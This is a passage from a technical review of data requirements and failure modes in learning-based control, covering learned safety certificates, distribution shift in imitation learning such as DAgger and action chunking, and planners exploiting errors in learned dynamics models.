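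*Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning via Sampling Complexity bounds* (Grohs and Voigtlaender, 2021) covers functions that networks can only approximate, with an error of about n^(−α) for a network with n weights. A large α means that small networks approximate them very well. However large α is, guaranteeing a worst-case error of ε over this class takes at least on the order of ε^(−d) samples, where d is the number of inputs. With six inputs, halving the error therefore multiplies the samples by at least 64. For networks with at most three layers, bounded weights and α = 1, the factor is 4,096. If depth is unlimited, no algorithm can guarantee that the worst-case error falls as any fixed power of the number of samples, N. Root-mean-square error is easier to reduce, because for large α some algorithm can lower it almost as fast as 1/√N for any number of inputs, so halving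 it takes about four times the data. These results are asymptotic and give no sample size for a particular accuracy, a limitation that the later theorem by Berner and colleagues removes.

### What known structure changes

These theorems may have little bearing on an actual plant. They show only that, for each algorithm, at least one function in a very large class makes it fail, and Berner and colleagues leave open whether such failures are typical. The response of a real plant, such as a cooling tower, is not chosen to have a bump exactly where the engineer took no measurement. Inertia, friction and heat capacity make most plants respond smoothly over much of their range, and engineers usually know a good deal about the equations that govern them. When an engineer builds that knowledge into the learning algorithm, the exponential growth can disappear. Many control loops also tolerate errors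 far larger than 1/1024.

In the simplest case, N samples exactly determine a polynomial in one variable with degree below N, so two such polynomials that agree at the samples agree everywhere. Berner and colleagues mention similar results for polynomials in many variables with few non-zero terms, and for certain classes of smooth functions. Grohs and Voigtlaender point out that sampling algorithms for classical smooth functions achieve the full theoretical accuracy of polynomial approximation. An algorithm could therefore fit a polynomial and then write it as a neural network, but most of the network's weights would be fixed in advance, and engineers don't normally use deep learning that way.

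*Barrier Certificate Synthesis for Non-Polynomial Robotic Dynamics via Polynomial Lifting* (2026) shows how this kind of structure can reduce the number of samples needed. The method rewrites a robot's equations in polynomial form before it searches for a certificate. With 50 samples, it certified an estimated 96.28% and 98.91% of the evaluation states on two robot models, compared with 80.61% and 81.05% for a baseline that represents the dynamics differently. With 1,000 samples, it certified more than 99% on both. These percentages measure how much of the test region the certificates cover.

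Knowing only the direction of an effect can be enough to bound what happens from states that were not simulated. A system is monotone if raising a state variable or an input never lowers any state variable at the next step. Traffic networks are a common example, with the number of vehicles on each road as the state. If only high traffic levels are unsafe, one simulation from the most congested state in a grid cell bounds what happens from every other state in the cell, without any slope limit. Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, use this bound to train neural certificates from a simulator. Under further assumptions about the cells, the number of simulations grows in proportion to the number of state variables. They certified a traffic network with 1,000 state variables and a network of oscillators with 13,659, where competing methods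 did not converge or ran out of memory.

The guarantee then depends on the system actually having the assumed structure. Alavi and colleagues assume monotonicity, usually based on the physics of the system, and their algorithm returns a valid certificate only if it terminates successfully. They note that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, which lets the method apply to more systems. But a finite set of simulations cannot establish that an arbitrary plant is monotone, because a small violation could lie between the simulated states. Such simulations cannot establish a polynomial form or a slope limit either, so the engineer needs some reason other than the data to assume these properties.

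### Data needs of learned certificates

A learned certificate has to satisfy its conditions throughout the operating domain, so a low average error is not enough if the worst-case error is large. A barrier certificate, for example, is a function V that is at most zero at every permitted starting state, positive at every unsafe state, and never goes from zero or below to a positive value as the loop runs. Training penalises violations only at sampled states. Dawson and colleagues warn that a training loss of zero is only statistical evidence that the conditions hold elsewhere. They wrote that, as of 2022, estimates of how much data certificate training needs rested "largely on intuition and experience". Their pendulum example has two state variables and uses 10,000 training states. Sampling six variables at the same density would take 10¹² states.

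Theory has since advanced mainly on the weaker question of how often the certificate fails for a randomly chosen trajectory. *Learning Stability Certificates from Data* (2020) gives an early bound for certificates that satisfy their conditions with a positive margin along n sampled trajectories. The probability that a new trajectory from the same distribution violates the conditions is at most about k/n, apart from constant and logarithmic factors, where k is the effective number of parameters. Doubling the number of trajectories therefore roughly halves the bound. Dawson and colleagues point out that the analysis covers only systems already known to be stable and does not extend to a controller learned together with its certificate.

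*Data-Driven Neural Certificate Synthesis* (Rickard, Abate and Margellos, 2025) gives a bound that does not depend directly on the number of parameters or state variables. The training algorithm keeps track of a subset of trajectories that would have produced the same certificate if used alone. If 10 trajectories out of 1,000 are enough, the other 990 have in effect served as successful tests. A new trajectory can invalidate the certificate only if it would have changed that subset. The counting argument from the 1,000 simulated trajectories puts the chance of this at roughly 10 in 1,001. The theorem gives a somewhat larger figure, which holds with a chosen level of confidence. The algorithm can also discard difficult trajectories to reach a lower training loss, but each discarded trajectory counts towards the subset and raises the bound. *Continuous-time Data-driven Barrier Certificate Synthesis*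 (2025) extends the approach to systems that evolve continuously instead of in steps.

Guarantees of this kind need only hundreds or thousands of trajectories because they allow some failures. Rickard and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier method that samples individual states and needs exponentially more samples as the dimension of the state space grows. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) illustrates the difference with a covering argument that bounds the violations of a learned Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that must decrease along every trajectory. For a robot arm with two joints, described by ten variables, the exponent in the bound is 1/12. The paper calls the bound informative with 10,000 to 100,000 samples per update if training also limits the network's slope. But with that exponent, going from 10,000 samples to 100,000 improves the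 bound by only about 17%, and halving it takes 4,096 times the data.

### Learning a plant's dynamics from trajectories

Covering the domain of a learned dynamics model is harder still, because each action variable adds a dimension. With six state variables and two action variables, the earlier grid has 50⁸, or about 4 × 10¹³, points. Collecting them would also require starting the plant in every state on the grid. Samari and colleagues observe that this is realistic mainly in a simulator. On a real plant, 10,000 consecutive steps may stay close to a single curve through the state space. Statistical guarantees also usually assume independent samples, so each sample may have to come from a separate run of the plant.

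Linear plants need far less data. If the next state is x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t), with six state variables and two actions, then eight noise-free steps can determine A and B exactly, and with them the plant's behaviour at every state. A single trajectory is enough if the recorded pairs of state and action vary in eight independent directions. Samari and colleagues describe how methods based on this idea give worst-case guarantees from one experiment, for linear plants and for some structured nonlinear ones. For general nonlinear plants, they report that the difference between a learned model and the true dynamics is still hard to quantify.

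The variety of the data can matter more than the amount. Consider again the plant x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t), with an operator who always applies u = −0.2x. Every recorded step satisfies x(t+1) = 0.8x(t), so if an engineer fits the model x(t+1) = a·x(t) + b·u(t), any pair with a − 0.2b = 0.8 fits perfectly. This includes the true values, a = 1 and b = 1, but also a = 0.6 and b = −1, which reverse the effect of the action. Even a million steps under the same operator would not distinguish the two models, but one step with a different action would. Applying u = 0.1 at x = 0 moves the real plant to 0.1, whereas the second model predicts −0.1.

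## Unrepresentative training data and the shift that feedback causes

The log of an operator who always applies u = −0.2x lacks persistent excitation. Control theorists, who were using this term by the mid-1980s, call data persistently exciting if the inputs vary enough to reveal the plant's dynamics. For the model x(t+1) = a·x(t) + b·u(t), this means that over every stretch of the log of some fixed length,

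sum of [v₁x(t) + v₂u(t)]² ≥ α > 0

for every pair of numbers with v₁² + v₂² = 1. The operator's log fails this test because 0.2x + u is zero at every step.

Adding a small random test signal to the operator's action fixes this. If the signal has a standard deviation of 0.05 and the next state has random errors of 0.01, 100 steps are enough to estimate b to within about 0.02. A test signal one tenth as large needs 10,000 steps for the same accuracy. Plant operators still have a reason to prefer the smaller signal, because it disturbs production less.

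Persistent excitation is enough for a linear plant, where the same a and b hold at every state. A nonlinear plant may respond differently at different states, so its data must also cover the operating domain. For example, ten thousand varied actions at 30°C may reveal very little about how the plant responds at 60°C.

### Large logs with narrow coverage

A plant that records its state once a second produces 31.5 million records a year. If a valve sticks twice that year, for a minute each time, 120 of those records show the fault, or about four in a million. A network can be badly wrong on all 120 with almost no effect on its average loss. The 120 records also come from only two events, so they contain much less information than records of 120 separate events would.

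A good controller narrows the data further. Consider the plant

x(t+1) = 1.1x(t) + u(t),

whose distance from the set point x = 0 grows by 10% a step if nobody acts. An expert applies u = −0.6x, which halves the distance at every step. Suppose that normally distributed disturbances with a standard deviation of 0.015 also push the state each second. The state then has a standard deviation of about 0.017, and its largest deviation in a whole year is about 0.1. Ten years of logging would extend that range by only about 7%. A sluggish controller, u = −0.2x, would spread the states twice as widely, so the log of a poorly controlled plant can be better training data.

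Skilled people produce narrow data for the same reason. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, trained a controller to steer a kart in a racing game by copying a human player. The track floats in space, so the kart can fall off anywhere. Each lap supplied about 1,000 pairs of image and steering command, but training on more laps did not reduce the number of falls. The player's laps were all very similar and didn't show how to recover from the mistakes the learned controller made.

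They saw the same thing in a Super Mario game, where the expert was a near-optimal planning algorithm that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The learned controller sometimes ended up right against an obstacle, a position missing from the demonstrations, and often stayed stuck there. Both learned controllers were linear functions of image features, so the complexity of a neural network did not cause their failures.

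### A controller that stays flat outside its data

Suppose an engineer trains a network on noise-free records of an expert's control law, u = −0.6x, all with |x| ≤ 0.1. The network fits these records exactly, but outside that range its output stays at −0.06 for x above 0.1 and +0.06 for x below −0.1. It would still score perfectly on a test set from the same log.

For x above 0.1, the loop with this network follows x(t+1) = 1.1x(t) − 0.06. The correction of 0.06 exceeds the plant's own drift of 0.1x only while x is below 0.6. The table shows what happens after a disturbance leaves the state at 0.5 or 0.7.

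| Step | Network from 0.5 | Network from 0.7 | Expert from 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| 1 | 0.490 | 0.710 | 0.350 |
| 2 | 0.479 | 0.721 | 0.175 |
| 3 | 0.467 | 0.733 | 0.088 |
| 10 | 0.341 | 0.859 | 0.001 |
| 20 | 0.012 | 1.273 | 0.000 |

The network recovers from 0.5, but it takes 17 steps to get back within 0.1, whereas the expert would need three. The state never returns from 0.7, because its distance from 0.6 grows by 10% at every step.

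If the network's output had continued outwards with any slope between −0.1 and −0.6 instead of staying flat, the state would have returned from every starting point. The flat and sloped versions fit the training records equally well, so whether the plant recovers from 0.7 depends on the network's architecture and the details of training.

### From the simulator to the plant

A simulator can supply the missing states, including dangerous ones, but it computes what happens there from its own equations. Suppose the real plant is x(t+1) = 1.1x(t) + b·u(t), where b is the strength of the actuator, and the simulator uses b = 1. In simulation, the law u(t) = −1.1x(t) brings the state to zero in a single step. If the real actuator is twice as strong, the loop becomes x(t+1) = −1.1x(t), and the state changes sign and grows by 10% at every step. More simulated data would not reveal this problem, because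 every simulated step uses b = 1.

Engineers often respond by varying the simulator's parameters during training, which they call domain randomisation. A controller u = −kx is stable for every b from 0.5 to 2 if k lies between 0.2 and 1.05, so training over that range of b would tend to produce a gentler law such as u = −0.6x. But this protects only against the kinds of error that engineers thought to include. If the real sensor reports the state one step late, the loop with b = 2 and k = 0.6 is unstable, although it is stable without the delay.

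Delays of this kind matter on real machines. In the *Physical Atari* experiments, slight timing differences between two identically built robots hurt a policy's performance in Pong. The policy had trained on only one of the robots, so its data didn't cover the other's timing. Further training on the second robot supplied some of the missing data.

### Compounding error

The shift can come from outside the controller, through a disturbance, a fault or a change of machine. A cloned controller can also cause it, because each of its errors changes the states it encounters next.

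Small errors are often harmless. If a network copies u = −0.6x but always adds 0.01, the loop follows x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + 0.01 and settles at 0.02, well inside the range of the training data. Errors become a problem when they take the plant to states where the network makes larger errors.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting cost can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose a task has T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and the learner picks a different action from the expert with probability ε in the states the expert visits. There are T chances to make a first mistake. After it, the learner may be in unfamiliar states and pay the full cost at each of up to T remaining steps. The expected extra cost is therefore at most

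T²ε.

With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the bound is 10, whereas isolated mistakes would add at most 0.1 to the expected loss. Doubling the task length doubles the loss from isolated mistakes but quadruples the bound.

Ross and colleagues point out that some problems really do behave this way. They cite a sequence-prediction example in which a predictor errs with probability ε when its input is the previous correct output. Fed its own outputs instead, it makes an expected

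T/2 − [1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)]/(4ε) + 1/2

mistakes. For the same ε and T, this comes to 4.7. The formula describes a yes-or-no sequence in which one mistake makes every later output wrong until another mistake cancels it.

### DAgger

Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which collects training data in the states that the learner itself reaches:

1. Record the expert and train a first controller on the records.
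2. Run that controller and note the states it visits.
3. Ask the expert which action it would take in each of those states.
4. Add these pairs to all the earlier data, train a new controller on the whole set and return to step 2.

At the end, the engineer keeps the controller that performs best in validation. In the flat-network example, a run that started at 0.7 would visit 0.71 and 0.721, and the expert would label these states with −0.426 and −0.4326. The next network would then learn to make much larger corrections in those states.

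In the kart game, DAgger collected one lap of data per round. After five rounds the kart almost never fell off the track, and after 15 it never did. In the Mario game, where a stage is about 4,200 to 4,300 units long, the controller travelled 2,980 units on average. Letting the expert choose some actions in the early rounds raised this to 3,030, possibly because Mario spent less time stuck in one place and the data became more varied.

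The theoretical guarantee replaces T²ε with a cost of about uTε, plus a constant. Here ε is the error of the best controller on the aggregated data, and u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. If the expert recovers within a few steps, u is small and the cost grows only in proportion to T. If one wrong action can ruin the rest of the task, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than before. The proof also assumes a strongly convex loss or a learning algorithm with a comparable guarantee, and neural-network training does not generally provide either.

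DAgger also has a practical drawback, because someone has to run a poorly trained controller to find out where it goes wrong. The kart-racing game puts a fallen kart back in the middle of the track, but a real aircraft cannot be reset this way after a crash.

### Exponential growth with continuous actions

In the T²ε bound, ε is how often the learner's action differs from the expert's. This measure works for button presses but not for forces or steering angles, because a network almost never outputs exactly the expert's number. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) show that a learner with n noise-free samples of a function with limited slope can reduce its typical error to about 1/n and still be slightly wrong with probability 1. In that case ε = 1, which makes the bound too loose to be useful.

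They measure the size of the error instead, and prove that it can grow exponentially with the task's length H. Their assumptions seem favourable to the learner. The expert and the plant are both deterministic and smooth, and the demonstrations contain no noise. The plant is stable both without a controller and under the expert's control, in the strong sense that the effect of any disturbance shrinks at least as fast as Cρ^t, for constants C ≥ 1 and ρ < 1. However, the learner isn't given the plant's equations and cannot experiment. It must also return a simple controller, meaning one that is smooth, has no memory and adds, at most, random noise that doesn't depend on the state.

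The theorem says that some problems of this kind allow the learner's error on the expert's states to fall to about εₙ with n demonstrations, while for any algorithm that returns a simple controller the worst-case error in the loop is at least a constant times

min{1.05^H · εₙ, 1/(ML²)},

where L limits the controller's slope and M limits how quickly the slope changes. The factor 1.05^H is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200. If εₙ falls in proportion to 1/n, each additional 100 steps therefore takes about 130 times as many demonstrations to keep the first term at the same size. The result covers behaviour cloning and also offline reinforcement learning, which learns from recorded data and may know the costs.

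#### Two plants with the same demonstrations

The proof relies on two plants that produce identical demonstrations but need different controllers. The following version sets the parameter in Simchowitz and colleagues' construction to 0.4. The state has two components, p and q, and the controller chooses two actions:

Plant 1: p(t+1) = 1.4p + 0.6q + u₁, q(t+1) = −0.6p + 0.2q + u₂

Plant 2: p(t+1) = −0.9p + 0.6q + u₁, q(t+1) = 0.2q + u₂

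Each plant has its own expert:

Expert 1: u₁ = −1.4p − 0.6q, u₂ = 0.6p

Expert 2: u₁ = 0.9p − 0.6q, u₂ = 0

In one step, each plant's own expert brings p to zero and multiplies q by 0.2. Both plants are also stable without control. If every demonstration starts at p = 0, p stays at zero and both experts apply u₁ = −0.6q and u₂ = 0, so the learner cannot determine which plant it has from such data, however much it collects.

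The learner must still choose what to do when p is slightly off zero. A smooth controller is nearly linear close to the origin, so one that copies the demonstrations has the form u₁ = kp − 0.6q there. The loop then multiplies p at each step by 1.4 + k in plant 1 and by −0.9 + k in plant 2. The factors are always 2.3 apart, so they cannot both lie between −1 and 1. The best compromise, k = −0.25, gives 1.15 and −1.15. At that rate, within 50 steps an error of 0.001 in p grows to more than 1.

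Plant 1 would be stable with no control, but applying none would not imitate the expert. The plant is stable without control only because p pushes q down and q then pulls p back, and the copied action −0.6q cancels that pull. A learner could keep the loop stable by departing from the demonstrations, but that departure is itself an error, which produces the second term in the bound.

The full proof must also show how p becomes nonzero. Some demonstrations start in another region of the state space, where the expert's action follows a nonlinear function that no learner can recover exactly from finitely many samples. The expert's action there takes the state exactly to the origin, but the learner's slightly wrong action leaves a small error in p, which the loop then amplifies.

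The argument holds only if the plant is unknown. An engineer who knew that it was plant 1 could choose k = −1.4 and remove the problem. More generally, Simchowitz and colleagues show that if the learned controller makes the loop stable in the strong sense above, the error in the loop is at most (2 + L)C/(1 − ρ) times the error on the expert's states, however long the task.

For plants that are unstable without control, they prove that the error can be worse, growing like 2^H up to a fixed limit. The theorem holds for any controller, including random ones and ones with memory. The construction needs more state variables for longer tasks (43 for 100 steps), so it does not apply to the one-variable plant in the flat-network example, even though that plant is also unstable.

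#### A simulated test

Simchowitz and colleagues trained networks on a four-variable version of the stable construction, with 8,192 demonstrations, and ran them for up to 32 steps. They measured how far the state strayed in the direction that the expert always keeps at zero. For ordinary behaviour cloning, this error rose during training while the validation loss fell, so selecting the network with the lowest validation loss would have given one of the worst controllers.

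Purely random actions produced larger errors at first, but the plant's stability kept those errors from growing, and over the longer runs random actions did better than every learned controller. This comparison applies only to the one direction in which the team measured error, since random actions don't imitate the expert. The team also built the plant to be hard to imitate, so the test shows that the effect can occur with ordinary training methods but not how common it is.

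### Data that shows recoveries

In the two-plant example, one demonstration with p = 0.1 would distinguish the two experts. Apart from the shared term −0.6q, expert 1 would respond with u₁ = −0.14 and expert 2 with +0.09.

Simchowitz and colleagues prove a general version of this remedy. At each step after the first, the expert's states must be spread smoothly over a region, with only a small share η of them near or beyond its edge. The expert must keep the loop stable, though the plant may be unstable without control. If the learned controller is smooth and already accurate enough on the expert's states, then its error in the loop is at most

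c · H · d · C²/(1 − ρ)² · (error on the expert's states + √η),

where d is the number of state variables and c depends on d and on the smoothness and size of the controllers' outputs. The multiplier in front of the imitation error now grows in proportion to H instead of exponentially. It also depends on how quickly the expert damps disturbances. With C = 1, the factor C²/(1 − ρ)² is 4 for ρ = 0.5 but 100 for ρ = 0.9.

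Experts seldom spread out their states voluntarily, so the engineer can push them. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, study a simple way of doing so. While the expert controls the plant, the equipment adds random noise to each action before carrying it out, but records the action that the expert intended. The log then shows how the expert corrects small deviations. The engineer mixes these trajectories with undisturbed ones and trains on both. For an equal mix, a smooth plant and an expert that keeps the loop stable, the total squared error over T steps is at most about

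constant × (T/σ²) × imitation error on the mixed data,

where σ is the size of the noise. Larger noise lowers this bound for a given imitation error, up to a limit that depends on how smooth the plant and the expert are.

Leaving out the undisturbed trajectories can do harm because, in a nonlinear plant, the noisy ones drift away from the expert's normal path. Zhang and colleagues prove that this drift can leave an error proportional to σ⁴ even when the demonstrations would otherwise be easy to copy. Recording the noisy action instead of the intended one is also a mistake. In their simulations of HalfCheetah, a running robot, it was catastrophic at the largest noise level, while training on the intended actions improved performance.

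With large enough noise, the method did about as well in HalfCheetah as DAgger and DART, which adapts the injected noise to the learner's errors. It needed only one round of data collection and never had to run a half-trained controller. Zhang and colleagues also found that the noise does not have to persistently excite every direction of the state space. The learner's mistakes enter the plant through its actions, just as the noise does, so the noise moves the state most in the directions where mistakes would grow fastest. Identifying the whole plant would require more varied data.

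This protection covers only states near those that the pushes can reach. In the flat-network example, the expert halves the deviation at every step, so random pushes of up to 0.1 on its action cannot by themselves take the state beyond 0.2. A network trained on the new log could still be flat from 0.2 onwards and fail after a large disturbance. Reaching 0.7 this way would take pushes of at least 0.35, nearly six times the largest action in the original log. The method therefore deals with the shift caused by a controller's own small errors, but large disturbances and faults require separate data.

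### Controllers that react less often

Action chunking leaves the demonstrations unchanged. The network receives the state, predicts a sequence of actions and carries out several of them before it receives the state again. If the plant is stable without control, errors shrink during these steps even though the network isn't using feedback to correct them.

Suppose the learner has plant 1 but behaves like expert 2. If it reacts at every step, it multiplies p by 2.3 each time. If it plans 20 actions from the current state, only the first responds to p, because the learner predicts that p will be zero from then on. The error in p rises to about three times its original size, then decays under the plant's own dynamics to 0.38 times its original size by the end of the chunk. If the learner behaves like expert 1 on plant 2, the error ends at 0.35 times its original size. A chunk of eight steps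 would be too short in the first case, since p would still be 2.4 times its original size when the network next observed the state.

Zhang and colleagues prove that if the chunks of actions are long enough, the squared error in the loop stays within a constant multiple of the squared imitation error, however long the task. The required chunk length grows only with the logarithm of the constants that describe the plant and the controller. The proof assumes that the plant is stable without control, and that the network's planned actions would stabilise the plant it implicitly predicts, which may differ from the real one.

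They tested the idea on tool_hang, a difficult simulated task for a robot arm, with 100 demonstrations. Carrying out slightly longer chunks of actions greatly raised the success rate. Networks that predicted many actions but carried out only one before predicting again did not improve in this way. Chunking works on the arm because the network commands positions and a fast, conventional controller moves the arm to them, which makes the combined system stable. HalfCheetah has no such controller, and chunking performed very badly there. The flat-network plant would have the same problem, since a deviation of 0.01 grows to 0.067 over 20 steps without feedback.

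Diffusion policies also change the form of the controller. They start from random noise and refine it into an action over several steps. Their randomness can therefore depend on the state, a case that the 1.05^H theorem for simple controllers does not cover. In the simulated test by Simchowitz and colleagues, a diffusion policy strayed less than ordinary behaviour cloning, and adding chunking reduced the error further. The researchers call their evidence for more complex controllers preliminary.

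A one-variable example from their paper shows how randomness can help. The state follows x(t+1) = ±1.1x(t) + u(t), and the learner doesn't know the sign. Any fixed rule u = kx makes the state grow for at least one of the two signs. A controller that chooses u = 1.1x or u = −1.1x with equal probability brings the state to zero half the time and otherwise multiplies its size by 2.2. After ten steps, the state is zero in all but one run in 1,024. In that run, if nothing limits the state, it is more than 2,600 times its original size. A controller with memory can avoid this risk by working out the sign from the last step and then cancelling the ±1.1x(t) term exactly.

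## Controllers optimised against a learned model

An optimiser that chooses actions with a learned dynamics model reaches unfamiliar states more directly than a cloned controller, which drifts into them through its own small errors. The optimiser compares many actions and picks the one with the best predicted result, but some predictions look best only because they are wrong. Engineers call this model exploitation, and it can make a controller unstable even when the model has no error on its test data.

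The log of the operator who always applies u = −0.2x to the plant x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) gives an extreme case, because the wrong model

x(t+1) = 0.6x(t) − u(t)

fits it exactly, test data included. An optimiser that uses this model to bring the state to zero in one step chooses u = 0.6x, which takes the real plant to 1.6x. From 0.1, the state grows to 0.16, then 0.256, and reaches 11 after ten steps. The model predicts zero every time.

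### Selection favours overrated plans

Optimisation also causes trouble when the model's errors are random and average out to zero. Suppose a planner compares n plans that are equally good in reality. The model's score for each plan is its true value plus an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The planner picks the highest score, so on average it overrates the chosen plan by the expected value of the largest error:

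σ · E[max(Z₁, …, Zₙ)] = σ ∫ z · nφ(z)Φ(z)^(n−1) dz,

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ its cumulative distribution.

| Plans compared | Average overestimate of the chosen plan |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54σ |
| 100 | 2.51σ |
| 1,000 | 3.24σ |
| 10,000 | 3.85σ |

Testing the model on randomly chosen plans would not reveal this bias, because it comes from choosing the plan the model rates best. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse, after the title of a 2006 paper by Smith and Winkler.

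Real plans differ in quality. If their true values are also normally distributed, with standard deviation τ, the chosen plan's expected predicted improvement over the average plan is part real gain and part error, in the ratio τ² to σ². With τ = σ and 1,000 plans, the model predicts an improvement of 4.58σ and the real improvement is 2.29σ, so searching still helps. Among plans that are all close to the best possible, τ is small compared with σ and almost all of the predicted improvement is error.

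Rare, large errors are more dangerous. A model might score 999 plans in 1,000 correctly but give its highest score to the remaining one, which ends in a crash. A planner that samples 10 plans at random will choose such a plan 1% of the time. With 1,000 samples it does so 63% of the time, and with 9,000 almost always, so a more thorough search makes the controller worse. As with the surging car, a random test set could easily miss the flaw. An optimiser that follows the gradient of the predicted score may reach the bad plan from neighbouring ones, without having to sample it by chance.

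### When a model reverses a ranking

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a formal definition. Write J_T(π) for the expected total reward of controller π under dynamics T, where a reward t steps ahead counts γ^t times its size for some discount factor γ below 1. The true dynamics T and the learned dynamics T′ are exploitable if there are two controllers, π and π′, with

J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π).

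In the opening example, the operator's law is the better controller in reality because it takes the state to 0.8x, while u = 0.6x takes it to 1.6x, but u = 0.6x ranks first under the learned model.

The paper proves that a reversed pair is unavoidable, with two exceptions, when the set of controllers is large enough to contain some controller together with every sufficiently small change to its action probabilities. The exceptions are when T or T′ gives every controller the same value, and when both rank all the controllers identically. Otherwise, a model that scores some unequal controllers as equal must also reverse the ranking of another pair. The theorem also applies to the set of near-optimal controllers, so discarding poor ones does not prevent reversals.

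The proof compares the gradients of a controller's value under T and T′. This value is a ratio of polynomials in the controller's action probabilities, so it changes smoothly. If some small change to a controller raises its value under T and lowers it under T′, the controllers before and after the change form a reversed pair. If no such change exists for any controller, the two gradients point the same way wherever both are non-zero, and the paper shows that this implies that the rankings are identical.

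The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, whereas positions, temperatures and forces vary continuously. It also does not establish how large the reversal is or whether an optimiser would find it. The two controllers might differ so little that choosing the wrong one would not matter in practice. The theorem does not apply to a short, fixed list of controllers, but the paper identifies no general condition that guarantees a safe model for such a list.

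### A safe planning horizon

To exclude negligible reversals, the paper introduces a tolerance ε and counts a reversal only if the two controllers' values differ by more than ε under both T and T′. Its second main result limits how far ahead a planner can look without risking one. Let δ be the largest total variation distance between the next-state distributions of T and T′ for any state and action. This distance is the most by which the two can disagree about the probability of any event. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no reversal larger than ε exists as long as the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is at most

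H(ε, δ) = ½ [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

For ε = 1, the maximum reward for a single step, δ = 0.01 allows a horizon of 11 steps and δ = 0.0001 allows 101. Making the model 100 times more accurate extends the safe horizon only about ninefold. The formula is tight, so any longer horizon is unsafe for at least one pair of models with that δ.

This result is hard to apply to a real plant. The number δ is a worst-case error over all states and actions, which an engineer cannot establish from a finite test set without further assumptions. Total variation distance also ignores how close the predicted state is to the actual one. If a plant moves to exactly 30.00°C and the model predicts exactly 30.01°C, the distance is 1, its maximum, and the safe horizon for ε = 1 is only two steps.

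### Missed grasps and other experiments

Exploitation does occur in simulated robots. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (Sommer and Schilling, 2026) trains a network to improve 25-action plans using a world model, which is a learned dynamics model that here works from camera images. The network revises each plan eight times, guided by the predicted outcome and its gradient. In one task, a robot arm must pick up a cube and move it to a target.

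A planner using the world model LeWorldModel succeeded in 92.7% of tests, although an arm that never moves succeeds in 56.0%. Sommer and Schilling inspected the failures and found that the model predicted a successful grasp even when the gripper had missed the cube. A more thorough search cannot fix this, because the model rates the false grasp as the best plan.

Sommer and Schilling then ran the trained planners in the simulator, collected 3,600 episodes per round, mixed them in equal parts with the original data, and retrained first the model and then the planner. Success rose to 95.0% with LeWorldModel. With a second world model, PLDM, it rose from 85.3% to 93.3%, which cut failures by more than half. The false grasps became much rarer in LeWorldModel. They report only results from before and after this process, so the comparison doesn't show whether the planner's own failures improved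 the model more than other new episodes would have. They say that characterising when exploitation recurs remains an open problem.

A planner can fail even with perfect predictions if it measures progress badly. Many planners score a plan by the distance between the predicted state and the goal in the network's internal coordinates. Sommer and Schilling prove that stretching those coordinates can change which of two goals looks closer while leaving every prediction exact. In a task with two rooms joined by a doorway, a standard sampling planner using LeWorldModel reached 13.3% of distant goals with internal distance and 73.0% with a learned estimate of the number of steps remaining. With PLDM, the same change made little difference (52.0% against 49.3%).

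Other evidence suggests that exploitation can be minor in practice. In *Dream-MPC*, Spieler and Behnke (2026) tested a planner on Acrobot Swingup, where the controller must swing a two-link pendulum upright. They compared predicted and actual returns (total rewards) over three training runs, with ten test episodes each, and found only small differences. They suggest that the short prediction horizon and replanning at every step prevented exploitation. The planner also searches very little, improving just five candidate plans with one gradient step each, and the largest of five independent normal errors averages only 1.16 standard deviations. However, the planner's average return was 147 on a scale of 1,000, so the result mostly concerns the model's accuracy for low-scoring behaviour. Spieler and Behnke caution that their models of other tasks may be less accurate.

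### Ensembles and uncertainty penalties

If engineers could tell where a model is unreliable, they could keep the optimiser away from those states. A common method has three steps:

1. Train several models on the same data, starting each from different random weights or giving each a different resample of the data.
2. For each state and action in a plan, measure how much the models' predictions differ.
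3. Subtract a multiple of this disagreement from the predicted reward, and optimise what remains.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Conservatism*, use the following measure of disagreement and penalised reward:

U(s, a) = average over state components of the standard deviation across models

penalised reward = reward − 10 · U(s, a).

MOPO, a 2020 method for learning from a fixed log, also penalises uncertain predictions. MOReL, from the same year, modifies the learned model so that a highly uncertain step leads to an absorbing state, which the simulated plant can never leave. This steers the optimiser away from such steps.

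The disagreement between models in an ensemble may be far smaller than their error. Suppose an engineer fits many models of the form x(t+1) = a·x(t) + b·u(t) to the operator's log by gradient descent, with random starting values of a and b that have mean zero and standard deviation 0.1. Training changes a and b only until a − 0.2b = 0.8, and leaves the combination that the log cannot determine at its starting value. The fitted values of b average −0.15 with a standard deviation of 0.10, so the true value of 1 is almost 12 standard deviations away. The spread correctly indicates that b is uncertain, but a penalty based on it could be much too weak.

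A penalty can also discourage good actions. Spieler and Behnke tested a penalty based on disagreement between a planner's estimates of future reward. Adding it to the planner TD-MPC2 lowered the average score on a set of humanoid-robot tasks from 761 to 166, almost entirely because of one reaching task, where the score fell from 5,037 to 399. The average fell only slightly on two other sets of tasks. The same penalty slightly helped a related planner, BMPC, on those two sets but lowered its average on the humanoid tasks from 769 to 608.

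Caution causes a further problem if the same controller collects the training data. Chen and colleagues point out that the controller avoids uncertain states, so the model never improves there. Their method, RECON, uses a second controller to collect data during 150 of every 500 steps. This second controller earns extra reward for reaching uncertain states if the model predicts that the main controller could return from them to expert-like behaviour.

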